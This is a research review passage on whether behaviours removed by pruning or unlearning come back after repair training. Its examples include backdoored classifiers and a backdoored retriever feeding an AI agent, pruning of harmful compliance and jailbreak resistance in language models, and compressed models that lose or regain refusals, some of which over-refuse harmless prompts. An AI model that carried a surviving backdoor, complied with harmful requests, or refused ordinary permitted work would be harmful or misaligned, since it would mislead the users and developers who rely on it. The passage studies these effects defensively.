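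Lo and colleagues ran a random-pruning baseline on DistilGPT2, deleting the same number of neurons without regard to what they represented. These are the overall F1 scores:

| Neurons deleted from DistilGPT2 | Before pruning | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most salient for places | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| Random | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

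Random pruning did more than four times as much damage as pruning the neurons that ranked highest for places. A simpler reading than the one Lo and colleagues give is that DistilGPT2 could mostly do without those top-ranked neurons, so pruning them left little for retraining to restore. Lo and colleagues consider the result expected because random neurons probably do not capture concepts that the task depends on, but that should make random pruning less damaging.

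The final score of 0.507 is also well above the original 0.434, so the model had not finished learning before it was pruned. Some of the gain after pruning was therefore ordinary learning, and training an unpruned copy for the same eight epochs would have shown how much. The paper reports no random baseline for DistilBERT, so it is unclear whether its collapse had much to do with places or whether deleting any half of its neurons would have had the same effect.

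### Backdoors as a cleaner test

Target and capability are hard to separate in these experiments because recognising places is part of recognising names. They are easier to separate with a planted backdoor, where accuracy on inputs without the trigger measures capability and the share of triggered inputs that produce the hidden behaviour measures the target. If the repair data contain no triggers, any return of the hidden behaviour must come from what is left in the weights.

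*Fine-Pruning* tested its defence on a face recogniser and a traffic-sign detector as well as the speech recogniser. The defence pruned one late layer of each network until clean accuracy had dropped by about 4%, then fine-tuned the network on clean data.

| Network | Backdoor success, no defence | After pruning | After pruning and fine-tuning | After fine-tuning alone | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy after pruning and fine-tuning |
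|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Speech | 77% | 13% | 2% | 44% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 29% | 92% | 84.9% | 87.3% |

Clean fine-tuning did not bring the backdoor back in any of the three pruned networks. A possible explanation from the linear theory is that a trigger that never occurs in ordinary data is close to orthogonal to that data, so training on the data does little to restore the response.

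The same separation makes fine-tuning alone an unreliable defence. Neurons that respond only to the trigger are inactive on clean inputs, so they receive almost no gradient and keep their weights. This fits the traffic-sign detector, where the backdoor still worked 92% of the time after fine-tuning, but it doesn't explain why fine-tuning alone was enough for the face recogniser. The traffic-sign figures also use a looser criterion, since any misreading of a triggered sign counted as a success for the backdoor.

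Pruning alone failed when the backdoor used the same neurons as ordinary recognition. In the speech recogniser, cutting backdoor success to 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55%. Adding fine-tuning on clean data lowered backdoor success to 0% for faces and speech and to 37% for traffic signs. In these networks, this training changed the neurons that carried the backdoor and weakened the backdoor instead of restoring it.

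### Backdoors that survive out of sight

A backdoor that no longer responds to its trigger may still be partly present in the weights. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested image classifiers after several defences, including neuron pruning. All the defences had reduced backdoor success to low levels. They then briefly trained the defended models on a small set of images, a few of which contained the trigger. The backdoor returned quickly, and in the pruned models its success rate recovered by about 82% on average.

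These images included the target, so the repair was not neutral. But Min and colleagues gave the same training to a model that had never learned the backdoor, and the backdoor's success rate stayed low. The few triggered images were not enough to teach the behaviour from nothing, so the defended models must have kept part of it. The DistilBERT experiment has no such comparison.

One defence still worked after the brief retraining. It trains the model on triggered images with their correct labels, so the defender must know the trigger. In one set of tests, backdoor success was 1.3% after this defence and 2.2% after the retraining.

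To explain the difference, Min and colleagues blended the weights of each backdoored model, *W*₀, with those of its defended version, *W*₁:

blended weights = (1 − *t*)*W*₀ + *tW*₁

At *t* = 1 the blend is the defended model, and lowering *t* moves it back towards the backdoored one. For the ordinary defences, backdoor success rose above 20% once *t* fell below 0.5. For the defence with correct labels, it stayed near zero until *t* fell below 0.2, when more than 80% of the blend came from the backdoored model. The ordinary defences left the model at weights where a short move back was enough to revive the backdoor. This is consistent with Siddiqui and colleagues' finding that distance from the original weights protects an unlearned model.

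Min and colleagues built a defence on this result. It uses an estimate of the trigger, since a real defender rarely has the trigger. At each training step, it calculates the gradient at a point partway back towards the backdoored weights, where the backdoor is stronger, and applies that gradient to the current weights. This larger correction moves the model further from its starting point. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, backdoor success after the brief retraining averaged 4.6% in one set of tests, and the defence had lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes, the figures were 7.5% and about 5 points.

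### Never removed, or removed and restored

A high target score after repair can mean that the repair restored the target or that the edit never removed it. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) illustrates this problem. The study tested defences on a retriever, a model that chooses documents for an AI agent to read. The retriever had a backdoor that made it return unhelpful documents for triggered questions. The study scored the agent's answers by F1, from 0 to 100, so a low score on those questions means that the backdoor still works.

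On questions that require evidence from several documents, the agent scored 54.0 on clean questions and 25.6 on triggered ones before any defence. Xu and colleagues then set the 30% of weights with the lowest magnitude to zero, kept them at zero, and trained the retriever on 27,500 clean examples for between 5 and 30 epochs. They report the version with the best triggered score, which still scored only 25.5 on triggered questions and 54.2 on clean ones. Longer training did not consistently help. On a second set of questions, clean and triggered scores differed by 24.1 points after the same treatment.

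Xu and colleagues don't report a score after pruning but before training, so pruning may have left the backdoor intact, or it may have disabled the backdoor and clean training may have revived it. The first is much more likely. Magnitude pruning removes small weights regardless of their role in the backdoor, whereas *Fine-Pruning* targeted neurons that clean inputs did not use. Clean training without any pruning also produced a triggered score of 25.5, so the results can be explained without assuming that the backdoor was disabled and then revived.

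A developer needs to know whether the edit failed to remove the target or the repair restored it. If the edit failed, the developer has to change it, because a different repair will not help. If the repair restored the target, changing the repair data or stopping earlier might be enough. The recovered fraction is not enough to distinguish these cases without the middle score, measured after the edit and before the repair.

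Xu and colleagues also tried a defence that plants a second, known backdoor and then trains it away, hoping to remove the original, unknown one too. In one version, the known backdoor worked 100% of the time after planting and 0% after removal, but the original backdoor persisted. A developer who measured only the known backdoor would have concluded that the defence had worked.

### Pruning harmful behaviour out of language models

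In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) pruned language models to stop them from complying with harmful requests. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the model's error on a harmful response, which estimates how the error would change if the weight were zero. They then deleted the weights that contributed most to harmful responses, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. Deleting 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful compliance, even under jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's refusals).

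Such a small edit did little general damage, although the models followed instructions less well and refused too often. The same method could not remove factual knowledge as cleanly, and it separated harmful behaviour from general ability less well in models without safety training. How much repair an edit needs therefore depends on how separate the target is from everything else, as well as on the pruning method.

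When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on harmful examples, most of the behaviour returned, though some of the new responses had the form of harmful instructions without usable content. They conclude that pruning had disrupted the production of harmful responses but left much of the underlying knowledge in place. Because the training data contained the removed behaviour, the result is weak evidence about whether ordinary repair training on harmless data would also bring it back.

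Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one field, such as medicine, can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues identified weights that contribute to this effect and deleted them before the fine-tuning. The models still learned to give the bad advice, but they misbehaved less outside that field. Deleting random weights did not reduce the misbehaviour. So in this case pruning gave some lasting protection, even against training data closely related to the behaviour it targeted.

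### Compressed models and refusals

When developers prune a language model only to make it smaller, any loss of safety behaviour is unintended, and they want repair training to reverse it. The same three scores show whether it does.

*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) measures only the damage from pruning, by comparing refusals in pruned and unpruned models. At a pruning ratio of 0.3, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 35% of the prompts it should have refused when pruned with an existing method, and 22% when pruned with a method designed to protect the parts that refusals depend on. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) repairs pruned models that handle both images and text by restoring a tiny proportion of the pruned weights, rather than by recovery training. It calculates the share of lost safety that the repair restores, using a formula equivalent to the recovered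 fraction.

Few studies appear to measure safety before pruning, after pruning and again after recovery training. In one of them, *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four language models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They tested refusals on 100 unsafe prompts and 100 harmless ones. The models refused between 66% and 97% of the unsafe prompts before pruning, and between 29% and 51% after it.

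The standard repair used 1 million tokens, divided equally among six kinds of data, one of which mixed harmful requests with harmless ones. The unpruned version of each model acted as the teacher and wrote the answers. Only answers that passed a quality check went into the repair data.

The clearest results come from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which before pruning refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. The standard repair brought back both behaviours. The repaired model refused 59% of harmless prompts, or 52% when the repair used 4.48 million tokens. After repair with a different mixture that left out the safety data, the model refused only 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. The teacher's useful refusals and its excessive caution both came back when the repair data included examples of its refusals, but neither fully returned without them.

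Dhoka and colleagues also averaged the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered, but this average alone would have hidden how many unsafe prompts the model answered. Qwen kept 96% of its original average after the standard repair and 99% after the repair without safety data, although it answered half of the unsafe prompts after the second repair.

General capabilities also recovered unevenly. Pruning left the models with at most 7% of their original scores on mathematics and on function calling (issuing correctly formatted commands to other software). The standard repair restored function calling to 54–97% of its original level but mathematics to only 15–38%, even though the repair data included problems from the same mathematics benchmark's training set. With 4.48 million tokens, mathematics reached 29–58%. A developer who tested only function calling could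 think the repair was nearly complete.

The models are small, and the refusal figures depend on a program that looks for typical refusal phrases. The program agreed with a human reader on 92% of a sample of 240 responses. Dhoka and colleagues did not check whether the answers to unsafe prompts were harmful.

Re-encoding can also make a wanted behaviour more durable. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, gradually remove the neurons that safe behaviour depends on while training the model to prefer safe responses, so that the behaviour re-forms elsewhere in the network. In tests on four models, this made safety much harder to remove by pruning and cut the success rate of some attacks by up to 90%. The same process could work against a developer who prunes an unwanted behaviour in small steps and retrains each time on data that still contains it, because each round might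 spread the behaviour more widely and make it harder to remove.

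## Experiments with a model that never saw the forgotten data

When accuracy on forgotten images rises during repair, the cause may be something left in the weights or a gain in general skill. To separate the two, experimenters give the same further training to the retrained reference, which can recognise those images only through general skill. Both models then learn whatever the repair data can teach about the forgotten images. If the unlearned model still ends up clearly more accurate on them, the likely cause is something the edit left in its weights. Siddiqui and colleagues count unlearning as successful if, after identical further training, the unlearned model does no better on the forgotten examples than the reference.

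The comparison has to use final scores rather than gains during repair, because an edit often damages general skill that the unlearned model then regains and the reference never lost. Only accuracy above the reference's final level has to be explained by leftover influence from the forgotten data.

This control requires an exact list of what to leave out and enough computing power to retrain the model, so Siddiqui and colleagues worked with small image classifiers. It is hard to identify which training documents taught a language model dangerous knowledge, and the model may infer some of that knowledge from permitted facts.

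### Forgetting 500 airplanes

Siddiqui and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million parameters, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 5,000 images each. Their forget set was 500 atypical airplanes, chosen using published scores of how consistently networks classify each image. They applied each unlearning method for 100 epochs, then fine-tuned the result for 10 epochs on the 49,500 retained images, including the other 4,500 airplanes.

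SCRUB trains the model to match the original's output probabilities on retained images and to differ from them on forgotten ones. Circuit Breakers pushes the model's internal activity on forgotten images away from the original's. Random relabelling gives every forgotten image a new random label at each step. These three methods all lowered accuracy on the forgotten airplanes to near the reference's level, just under 50%. Fine-tuning on the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten images, then raised it to nearly 100%, while the reference's accuracy stayed the same. The recovered fraction for the target was therefore close to 1.

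When the 500 atypical images came from all ten classes, the reference model recognised far fewer of them, but several unlearned models again reached nearly 100%.

Siddiqui and colleagues also added 10 or 100 of the forgotten images to the repair data and tested on the remaining forgotten images. In the airplane experiment, this slightly raised the reference model's accuracy, and the increase measures how much a model can learn about the remaining images from the added ones. In the ten-class experiment, the reference model did not improve, presumably because unusual images of different things have little in common.

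A common privacy test would not have predicted these results. It uses a model's error on an image to guess whether the image was in the training data, so 50% accuracy is chance. The test was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the reference. A method called TAR, which simulates later fine-tuning during unlearning to resist it, added no protection in these experiments.

### Why the forgotten images had to be unusual

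The experiment cannot reveal leftover influence when the forgotten images are typical airplanes. The reference model never saw them, but it classifies them almost perfectly because they look like the airplanes it was trained on, so an unlearned model that reaches 100% after repair has only matched the reference. A random selection of airplanes gave nearly the same result, since most images in a class are typical.

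The jump from 50% to 100% therefore applies to the images that are hardest to forget, and a developer deleting a random sample should not expect a similar jump. Its absence doesn't show that the sample's influence is gone from the weights, because accuracy cannot reveal that influence on images the model would get right anyway.

Unlearning can also lower accuracy too far. Random relabelling pushed accuracy on typical airplanes far below the reference's level, although a model that had never seen those airplanes would recognise them. If repair then raises accuracy to the reference's level, it has corrected this error, and the rise is not evidence that a trace of the forgotten data remained.

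### Repairing with images the model has not seen

Siddiqui and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with CIFAR-10's test images in place of the retain set. Accuracy on the forgotten images still recovered, but less than with the retained training images. The gap was clearest when the repair data included few or no forgotten images, and it narrowed as they added more. They also tried heavily compressed versions of the test images, and the retain set again restored the most accuracy.

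The linear theory of recovery, in which retraining on old material pulls the weights back towards their original values, suggests a reason. The original model got some of the test images wrong, so learning them pulls the weights partly in other directions. Siddiqui and colleagues did not test this explanation. The small number of test images, only 10,000, may also have contributed. Developers who retrain on fresh data of the same kind may reduce target return, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that they would prevent it.

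### Weight distance and linear mode connectivity

Some methods held up better. One, which the paper calls Catastrophic Forgetting, fine-tunes on the retain set with strong weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights towards zero unless they help the network fit the retained data. Another, L1 Sparse, also fine-tunes on the retain set, but with a penalty that drives many weights to exactly zero. Fine-tuning with neither penalty never made the network forget the images.

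Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a property of the weights that would predict which unlearning methods resist relearning. Their simplest predictor is the distance between the weights before and after unlearning, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random relabelling moved the weights only a short way, while the two methods with penalties moved them further.

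Their other predictor is linear mode connectivity, which uses the same blending of weights that Min and colleagues applied to backdoors. If *L*(*t*) is the model's error when a share *t* of the blend comes from the second network, the two networks are linearly connected when

*L*(*t*) ≤ (1 − *t*)*L*(0) + *tL*(1)

for every *t* between 0 and 1. A rise above this line is a barrier. The original model and the reference had a high barrier between them, even though both had started training from the same random weights. Catastrophic Forgetting and L1 Sparse also produced barriers, but SCRUB did not. With no barrier in the way, fine-tuning can move the weights back towards the original without passing through a region of high error.

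Behaviour can change unevenly along such a line. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) blended original and unlearned language models and found that the blends often behaved much like the original along much of the path, then changed sharply. If the change comes close to the unlearned end, a short move back could undo most of the forgetting. The paper also compared unlearned models with retrained ones and found that most pairs were not smoothly connected on measures of forgetting, even when their general performance was similar. A model can therefore match a retrained model's scores without having reached a similar solution.

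Distance predicts recovery less well in language models. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) compared 30 unlearned versions of two Llama 3.2 models. The rank correlation between distance and the amount of forgotten text that came back was −0.36, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less recovery. The correlation weakened to −0.10 when they left out the versions made with their own pruning method. Their fine-tuning data included the forgotten text, so this is not a direct test of repair on retained data alone.

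In another experiment, the researchers added random noise to a model with 14 billion parameters. The noise moved the weights nearly as far as their pruning method had, but accuracy on questions about cyberattacks fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. The distance the weights move is therefore a useful predictor only once a developer has checked that the targeted knowledge is gone.

Chen and colleagues argue that the location of the edit matters more. If a weight's input is zero on all the retained data, training on only those data does not change the weight, so an edit made there will survive. The same is true of backdoor neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. A score based on this idea measures whether an edit falls on weights that matter more for the forgotten text than for the retained text. Its correlation with recovery was −0.78, or −0.74 without their own method. The score separates pruning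 from ordinary unlearning much better than it ranks ordinary unlearning methods.

### Methods that move the weights further away

Siddiqui and colleagues built three methods on their predictors:

- **Added noise** (Weight Distortion) adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set.
- **A distance term** (Weight Dist Reg) rewards distance from the original weights while training on the retain set.
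- **A loss barrier** (CBFT) raises the error halfway between the original weights and the current ones, while keeping the error on the retain set low at the current weights.

The noise method is a damaging edit followed by a repair pass, and it never uses the forget set. Noise and the distance term moved the weights furthest and gave the most resistance. The loss barrier method worked less well on CIFAR-10, where it produced a large barrier but moved the weights only a modest distance. It did resist well on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that distance predicts resistance more reliably than the loss barrier does.

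They also tested the noise and distance methods on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, again with atypical images as the forget set:

| Model | Forgotten images, before repair | Forgotten images, after repair | Test images, before repair | Test images, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 67.5% | 63.5% | 87.3% | 86.4% |
| SCRUB | 85.7% | 93.4% | 85.8% | 86.5% |
| Added noise | 74.0% | 78.9% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
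| Distance term | 84.4% | 73.9% | 83.7% | 84.3% |

After repair on the retain set, both new methods were about 2 points less accurate than SCRUB on the test images. With the distance term, accuracy on the forgotten images ended closest to the reference, but still 10 points above it. SCRUB's accuracy on those images was already 18 points above the reference before repair, so most of its final excess came from incomplete unlearning, and repair added less than 8 points.

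The cost was higher on CIFAR-10. One epoch of Catastrophic Forgetting left a model that still recognised all the forgotten images and scored 93.8% on the test set, so it can stand in for the original in calculating recovered fractions. These are the results after 100 epochs of unlearning and then repair on the retain set:

| Method | Forgotten images | Test images | Target recovered | Capability recovered |
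|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 41.8% → 66.1% | 88.2% → 92.8% | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Added noise | 45.8% → 58.6% | 86.0% → 89.6% | 0.24 | 0.47 |

For both methods, repair restored about twice as large a share of the lost capability as of the target. Less of the target returned with the noise method, but the repaired model finished about 4 points below the original on the test set, compared with 1 point for Catastrophic Forgetting. Siddiqui and colleagues found the same trade-off across their experiments, with the lowest test accuracy in the methods that best resisted the target's return.

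A hundred epochs of unlearning took about 2.5 hours, and training the original network took about 3, so a developer who needs that many epochs might as well retrain. The noise method gave similar protection after one epoch, with 61.1% of the forgotten images recognised after repair. Catastrophic Forgetting needed all 100 epochs, since after 10 the model still recognised 94.5% of the forgotten images before any repair.

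The distance term was also sensitive to its settings. When Siddiqui and colleagues used the same settings on ResNet-34, a network with nearly twice as many parameters, the method lost its resistance. They suspect the settings needed retuning.

### Forgetting a whole class

Repair on retained data had a very different effect in *Class Machine Unlearning for Complex Data via Concept Inference and Data Poisoning* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which removed entire classes. The method finds a distinctive visual feature of the class, such as a deer's antlers, and covers it with a patch from another class, such as an airplane's propellers. It then labels the altered image "airplane" and fine-tunes the network on it along with the retained data. Changing the labels without altering the images worked just as well in their tests. Accuracy on deer in CIFAR-10 and on boys in CIFAR-100 fell to zero.

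They then trained all the weights for ten more epochs on the retained classes. Test accuracy was 0.039 on deer and 0.000 on boys. When they instead added the missing class to the data, accuracy on deer reached 0.990 after one epoch. Accuracy on boys reached 0.630 after one epoch and 0.710 after ten.

*Relearn time*, the number of epochs a model needs to regain its old accuracy on forgotten data, is an established test of unlearning. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, explains that a short time suggests leftover information. In this experiment, however, most of the speed came from general skill at learning a new class. When Chang and colleagues gave the same data to their retrained reference, which had never seen it, the reference reached 0.963 on deer and 0.520 on boys after one epoch. The unlearned model's small lead could reflect a leftover trace, although the test set has only 100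 images of boys.

Chang and colleagues did not report how the reference model responds to retained classes alone. This matters less than it would for the airplanes, because the unlearned model stayed so close to zero that there was little recovery to explain.

### Why a missing label may make the difference

This is plausibly because the other 4,500 airplanes were still labelled "airplane", whereas no retained image was labelled "deer". A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores to probabilities. In standard training, the gradient on a class's score is the class's probability, minus 1 if the class is correct. Suppose the network gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for deer. The gradients are −0.10, 0.08 and 0.02. Training moves scores against their gradients, so it raises the cat score and lowers the other two. If no image is labelled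 "deer", every retained image pushes the deer score down.

In the last layer we can follow this push from one image to another. Let *h*(*x*) be the list of features that the earlier layers compute for image *x*, and *p* the probability of deer on that image. The deer score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. A training step of size η on a retained image *x* changes the deer score on any other image *z* by

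−η*p*(*h*(*x*)·*h*(*z*) + 1).

A ResNet's final features are never negative, so the dot product is never negative either, and the deer score can only fall or stay the same. Retained airplanes raise the airplane score, including on forgotten airplanes with similar features.

This calculation assumes that the earlier layers stay fixed. Chang and colleagues trained every layer, which also changes the features and may explain why accuracy on deer rose slightly to 0.039. They use the same gradient to explain why relabelled images weaken a class, but applying it to repair on retained images is an inference.

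Other experiments support the predicted direction. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned trained classifiers on all classes except one, with no other edit. Accuracy on the missing class fell from 94.0% to 47.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.4% to 53.2% on CIFAR-100. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) report that fine-tuning as an unlearning method reduced accuracy on the missing class to zero, whichever CIFAR-10 class was removed. Siddiqui and colleagues, as noted above, could not make a network forget 500 atypical images by plain fine-tuning on the rest. The studies used different settings, but they suggest that training on retained data lowers accuracy on a missing class and does little to make a network forget individual examples of a class that remains.

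The label explanation can account for only part of the airplane result. The reference model had also trained on the other 4,500 airplanes, yet it still got about half of the atypical ones wrong. Having the label in use may allow accuracy on the forgotten images to recover, but a recovery to nearly 100% also requires something left over from the original training.

### What survives in a network that has lost a class

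A network whose accuracy on a forgotten class stays at zero during repair may still have features that can identify that class. Gao and colleagues tested for this by training a new linear classifier on each network's final features, using labelled images of every class. After random relabelling, the network itself scored 0% on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, but the new classifier trained on its features scored 92.5%. The classifier trained on features from the reference model, which never saw the class, scored 77.4%. General visual features were therefore enough for most of the accuracy, and leftover influence may explain the other 15 points. When one class was removed from CIFAR-100, the reference's features gave 85.2% and the relabelled model's gave 79.0%, so the relabelled model's score was not evidence of leftover influence.

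Dehghani and colleagues revived classes without any real images. They generated random feature vectors, kept those that the last layer classified least confidently, labelled them as the forgotten class and retrained only that layer. They also trained on vectors that the layer confidently classified as retained classes, to protect its performance on those classes. For DELETE, one of ten unlearning methods they tested, average accuracy on the forgotten class rose from 0% to 95.2% across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, compared with a rise to 32.7% for the reference.

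The reference model also partly recovers the forgotten class, so a developer cannot treat every revived class as a failure of unlearning. On CIFAR-100, the reference recovered to 46.7%, while models unlearned with SalUn, which updates only the weights most relevant to the forget set, recovered to 35.7%. Dehghani and colleagues therefore compute a score for each forgotten class that combines its recovery with preservation of the other classes, then subtract the reference's result for that class.

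These results fit the label explanation. Features that could support the class often survive, but retained images don't teach the last layer to connect them to the missing label. A low score after ordinary repair may therefore mean only that the repair lacked the right training signal.

Several differences still confound the comparison between airplanes and deer. Chang and colleagues used a different network and unlearning method from Siddiqui and colleagues, who also chose atypical images, whereas a whole class consists mostly of typical ones. A cleaner test would use the same method to remove 500 deer from one copy of a network and all 5,000 from another, then repair each copy on its retained images and compare it with its own retrained reference.

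## Repair methods compared on the same edit

Most of the experiments so far varied the edit or the deleted data and used ordinary fine-tuning as the repair. A developer can also vary the repair by starting from different weights, training towards different answers, or correcting the weights without any training. If one of these methods restores capability without bringing back the removed behaviour, the developer can keep an edit that ordinary fine-tuning would undo.

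### Rewinding after pruning

Renda and colleagues compared three ways of retraining a pruned network. One of their networks, an image classifier, originally trained for 182 epochs. Its learning rate was 0.1 for the first 91 epochs, 0.01 for the next 45 and 0.001 for the rest. If the pruned network retrains for 91 epochs, the three methods work like this:

| Method | Starting weights | Learning rate |
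|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | From epoch 182 | 0.001 throughout |
| Learning-rate rewinding | From epoch 182 | 0.01 for 45 epochs, then 0.001 for 46 |
| Weight rewinding | From epoch 91 | 0.01 for 45 epochs, then 0.001 for 46 |

Renda and colleagues tested fine-tuning, weight rewinding and learning-rate rewinding on three image classifiers and a translation network. After light pruning, all three methods could match the original accuracy. After heavy pruning, fine-tuning lost the most accuracy and learning-rate rewinding lost the least. Both kinds of rewinding beat fine-tuning when retraining lasted between 25% and 90% of the original training time. Rewinding the weights to the start of training lowered accuracy when the pruning had deleted individual weights, but not when it had deleted whole filters. By repeatedly deleting 20% of the weights and replaying the full learning-rate schedule,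 they made one network almost six times smaller with no loss of accuracy.

Weight rewinding discards much of the original training, but its results were close to the best. Renda and colleagues conclude that the choice of which weights to keep is itself a valuable product of pruning.

### What rewinding could bring back

Renda and colleagues measured accuracy and did not test whether a removed behaviour returned, so what follows is inference. The effect of weight rewinding should depend on when the network learned the behaviour. Suppose an attacker planted a backdoor during the last 20 of the 182 epochs. Rewinding to epoch 91 returns the surviving weights to their values from before the backdoor existed. Retraining on clean data then has no backdoor to revive, though the choice of which weights to keep may carry a slight trace of it, because the developer made that choice after the backdoor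 was planted.

If the training data contained the target from the beginning, the network has probably learned it by epoch 91. Rewinding then returns every surviving weight to a value that helped to produce the target, and only the absence of the deleted weights keeps the network from producing it again. This case is probably the more common one for facts and concepts. The range where both kinds of rewinding beat fine-tuning begins 10% of the way through training, and a network may learn a common concept sooner than that.

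Weight rewinding also normally replays the original data, so the developer has to remove the forget set first. Rewinding to epoch 0 then amounts to training a pruned network from scratch on the retain set, which is close to producing the retrained reference. Rewinding to a later epoch takes less compute but keeps more of what the network had learned from the forget set.

Learning-rate rewinding starts from the final weights, so it keeps any trace of the target that survived pruning. In the linear theory, the share of an edit that repair undoes depends on the number of steps times the learning rate. In the example above, this product is about 5.5 times as large for learning-rate rewinding as for fine-tuning. If fine-tuning would reverse 3% of a component of the edit, learning-rate rewinding would reverse about 15%. Real networks may behave differently, because larger steps can also move the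 weights further from their original values, which Siddiqui and colleagues found helps keep removed behaviours from returning.

### Rewinding to choose a checkpoint

In unlearning, "rewinding" can also mean returning to a saved copy of the network without retraining it. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) use it this way in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, which introduced SCRUB. The developer saves a copy after each epoch of unlearning, then measures the final network's error on held-out examples of the same kind as the forget set. The network never trained on these examples, so this error estimates the error a model would have on the forget set if it had never seen it. The developer then picks the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that estimate.

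The rule is meant to avoid forgetting too much, since an unusually high error on an example can reveal that someone deleted it. The same rule could limit how much of the target returns during repair. A developer could save copies throughout a repair pass and choose one that regained most of its capability before its target score passed the estimate. This would work only if capability returns faster than the target, as it does in the linear theory when the edit lies partly along minor components. The rule also relies on an average score, which can match the reference even when individual examples still carry a trace.

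### Impair, then repair

UNSIR, which Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues introduced in *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning*, follows the impair-repair pattern described earlier. In the impair step, the network trains on some retained data and on noise images that maximise its error on the unwanted class.

Vahedifar and colleagues ran UNSIR as a baseline, using a tenth of the retained data and between one and three epochs of repair. They compared it with plain fine-tuning on retained data:

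| Dataset and network | Accuracy on the deleted class, UNSIR | Accuracy on the deleted class, fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 0.0% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 43.2% | 26.2% |
| CIFAR-100, small convolutional network | 37.3% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 44.7% | 36.3% |

UNSIR removed the class better than fine-tuning in only one of the four cases, although the CIFAR-10 fine-tuning results varied by more than 40 points between runs. Vahedifar and colleagues report UNSIR's scores only after repair, so it is unclear whether its 43.2% score is due to a weak impair step or to the repair bringing the class back.

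### One edit with and without its repair

For their own method, Vahedifar and colleagues also report what happens when they leave out the repair, which supplies the missing middle score. Their edit first measures how strongly each weight affects the error on retained data and on the data to be deleted, using the average squared gradient. It then treats weights differently according to the two scores:

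- Weights that matter mainly for the deleted data get new random values.
- Weights that matter for both move so as to raise the error on the deleted data, but only after the method removes the part of the move that would affect the retained data. If *g* is the gradient on the deleted data and *r* the gradient on the retained data, the weights move along *g* − (*g*·*r*/|*r*|²)*r*.
- The edit leaves all other weights alone.

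The second rule is a limited version of the orthogonal edit from the linear theory. It protects against only one average direction, while the full version protects against every direction in the retained data. This protection matters a great deal because few weights serve the deleted data alone. Vahedifar and colleagues examined networks after the final task and found that such weights made up 0.06% of the total. Between 59% and 95% of the weights in use mattered for both the deleted and the retained data.

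The repair then trains the edited network on a tenth of the retained data, with the pre-edit network as teacher. These are average accuracies over three runs with the small convolutional network:

| Deleted data | Before the edit | After the edit | After repair | Retrained reference | Retained data, after the edit → after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 airplanes, with their own label | 91.2% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 84.1% → 91.7% |
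| CIFAR-10 airplanes, sharing a label with another class | 96.0% | 9.1% | 69.2% | 28.7% | 38.0% → 89.8% |
| 500 random CIFAR-10 images | 99.7% | 71.8% | 96.9% | 91.3% | 66.2% → 89.9% |
| CIFAR-100 apples, sharing a label with similar classes | 95.0% | 32.0% | 92.3% | 90.7% | 71.5% → 77.2% |

The two airplane rows come close to the test that the deer and airplane experiments lacked. Repair removed the remaining accuracy on airplanes when they had their own label, but raised it from 9.1% to 69.2%, about 40 points above the reference, when they shared a label with images that stayed in the training data. This fits the idea that a deleted class can return more easily if its label is still in use. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the second edit did much more general damage and the teacher could hide the deleted label only in the first case.

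For the apples, repair restored 96% of the accuracy the edit had removed, but the reference scored 90.7%, so nearly all of the final score could come from general skill. The scores straight after the edit are rough, with standard deviations between runs of 16 to 55 points for the deleted data.

### When the repair does the deleting

When a whole class is deleted, much of the result comes from masking that class in the teacher's output, which trains the student never to choose it. Vahedifar and colleagues tested the mask on a network that learned CIFAR-10 as five tasks of two classes each. They deleted one class after the third task. The edit alone removed almost nothing, leaving accuracy on that class at 96.0%. Accuracy was 95.0% after repair with an unmasked teacher and 5.8% after repair with a masked one.

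Using more data for the repair made the deletion more complete, whereas a longer or larger repair usually gives the removed behaviour more chance to return. Accuracy on the deleted class was 62.9% when the repair used 1% of the retained data, 25.4% with 5% and zero with 25%.

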